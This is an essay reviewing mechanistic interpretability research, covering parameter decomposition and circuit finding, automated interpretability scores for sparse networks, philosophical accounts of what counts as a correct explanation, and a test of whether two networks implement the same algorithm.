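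The decomposition is far from exact when its unimportant parts are switched off or weakened. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. When the unimportant parts were weakened at random instead, the figure was 27%. A longer search could still find combinations of weakened parts that completely ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because an optimiser can also exploit tiny amounts of interference that would rarely matter in practice.

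Preferring a readable account can mislead, as one case study shows. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. The researchers found a circuit with 14 parts when it only had to work with everything else switched off. When the circuit also had to keep working under damaging combinations of the other parts, it needed 158. The smaller circuit shows some of the main pathways and is much easier to follow, but it fails completely under the stricter test.

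The larger circuit's attention outputs in the second of the model's four layers seemed not to matter when everything outside the circuit was switched off, because the model still predicted the bracket with near certainty without them. But removing them from the intact model lowered the bracket's probability to 0.015.

The method assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs, and that a part is simple if it reads one number, writes in one direction and matters only occasionally. Bushnaq and colleagues call these properties stand-ins for computational simplicity and have no reason to think they are the best ones. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one part influences another but not how to calculate the output, so a reader still has to run the model to know what it will predict.

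### Who reads the descriptions?

Researchers usually measure how understandable a part is with a language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained their five-layer networks on short children's stories. They then picked 100 hidden units from a network and showed GPT-4o-mini the texts that activated each unit most strongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the unit and used only that description to sort 20 new texts, ten that activated the unit and ten that didn't. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

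| Network | Hidden units per layer | Limit on active units | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small dense | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, with similar prediction error to the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Comparing the last two rows is the most informative, since these networks differ only in the limit on active units. The limit may also make the test easier. A unit in the sparse network is active only if it is among the eight strongest of 8,192, which probably makes the texts that activate it more distinctive.

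The sparse network also had small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicted "eat" with probability 0.98. When the researchers switched off all but eleven units, the network kept 95% of that probability. When they switched off only those eleven, it kept a fifth, so other units also contributed. They repeated the search for a small circuit on 15 more prompts, and 14 had one of at most 50 units that passed the 95% test. The median size was 12.

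A score like this makes it practical to compare thousands of units, and Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with people's judgments of how interpretable a unit was. But random networks can also score well, and the test covers only one unit at a time. It measures whether a description predicts when the unit is active, not whether it predicts the model's next word.

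Bushnaq and colleagues' test has similar limits. It gives a language model several texts for which a part is important and one for which it isn't, and the model has to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored very low importance values, their parts scored about as well as those from standard methods that imitate a layer's activations. But when they read the examples themselves, they noticed two parts that mostly responded just after the first token of a text, a pattern the automatic labels had missed. They also couldn't work out what one part in the bracket circuit was doing.

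In one experiment, researchers used an explanation to change the model. They found a part that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and rewrote its output direction to favour the letter "o". As they had predicted, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning on ten examples had more side effects on general text. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an edit would work.

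A more direct test would be to give people the descriptions and connections of a circuit, then ask them to predict how the model will respond to new prompts or to the removal of a unit. A comparison group would see only examples of the model's behaviour. A language model can't fully replace the people in this test, because it can keep track of far more descriptions at once and may recognise patterns that mean nothing to most people.

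### Is there one right decomposition?

People can test whether an explanation helps them without agreeing on what would make it correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity in its training data, and its internal computation must contain that regularity. A correct explanation should therefore match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By this standard, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. For example, the three majority networks have the same outputs, but only one of them computes products.

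The view has two problems. The first is that comparing an explanation's steps with a network's activations requires an alignment map, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. The second is that people may not be able to understand what they extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network depends on it and nobody could translate it into human terms. They conjecture that people can understand everything important about how such systems behave, or in a weaker version, most of it. They call this explanatory optimism. They don't argue that it is true, only that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weaker version is.

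The weaker version also needs a measure of "most". Variance explained is one possibility, but the clock formula explained 75% of the variance in a network that used the pizza algorithm. By that measure, someone could count as understanding most of a network's behaviour and still be wrong about how it works.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there must be a single true decomposition. Their best argument comes from biology. A neuron's firing is one step in a brain circuit's mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, which involves channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what we want to explain. Similarly, a larger SAE that splits one feature into several has failed only if we assume that features have one correct size. They would judge a decomposition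 by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

This standard still excludes the random split of a weight matrix, which supports none of these things. But the standard makes it harder to tell a useful finer description from an artefact of the method. The lookup table of weights, an extreme case of splitting, would predict the model's outputs perfectly on the training texts. We can reject it only by requiring predictions for new texts or new interventions, and a sufficiently narrow purpose might not need either.

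Two experiments suggest that the choice of decomposition is not completely free. Korznikov and colleagues knew which directions each layer of their sparse network added together, so they could check whether an SAE found them. Given the right dictionary size and number of active features, the SAE rebuilt the layer's output with a relative squared error of 3.8%, but the best match for each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.465. A network trained to predict the layer's output from its input did better, at 0.709. In a network built this way, some decompositions are closer than others to the parts that do the computing.

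Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether the limit was half that of the main experiment or four times it. (They counted active parts differently in this test.) The dictionaries of standard methods kept growing as the limit rose. The steady number is some evidence that the weights favour a certain level of detail, but the training penalties also affect it, and other penalties might lead to a different one.

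In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without requiring anyone to describe it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They score the pair 1 if a network's activations resemble those of its own variants no more than those of the other network, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

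They tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. With 100 variants of each, the score was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", the score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

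If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the method compares activations only up to a linear transformation, so it might treat two networks as different when they store the same variables in different non-linear ways. Sun and Toneva also have to choose a level of abstraction first, because they found that the definition of equivalence doesn't work without one. So even an objective test of sameness includes the kind of choice that Williams and colleagues describe.

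Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers treat the kind of part they study as a hypothesis and test it against neighbouring levels. If a unit seems to represent something, for example, they can check whether the other units carry the same information without it. Researchers should also look for what stays the same across training runs, which for SAEs may be the space that the features span rather than the features themselves. The question we ask determines which levels are worth trying, but experiments can still show that we chose the wrong one.

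### If only a machine can use it

To count as an explanation, a decomposition that only a machine can use has to offer something the original weights don't, such as far fewer parts to check, or a correct forecast of what an edit will do before anyone runs the edited model. A computer could store all 10,000 parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition and calculate the effect of changing any of them, but it can do the same with the original weights, which hardly count as an explanation of themselves.

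Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the structure inside a network is an explanation even if nobody has understood it yet, but that interpretability succeeds only when someone understands it. The strong form of their optimism allows people concise explanations, memory aids, other tools and as much time as they need. With that much help, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Given enough time and paper, a person could do every multiplication in a language model by hand and get the right next word without any idea why it was right.

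According to Williams and colleagues, whether a person must be able to follow the decomposition depends on its purpose. An automatic monitor for a dangerous behaviour might work well with parts that no person can interpret, but someone deciding whether to trust its warnings on a new kind of input needs to know what those parts respond to.
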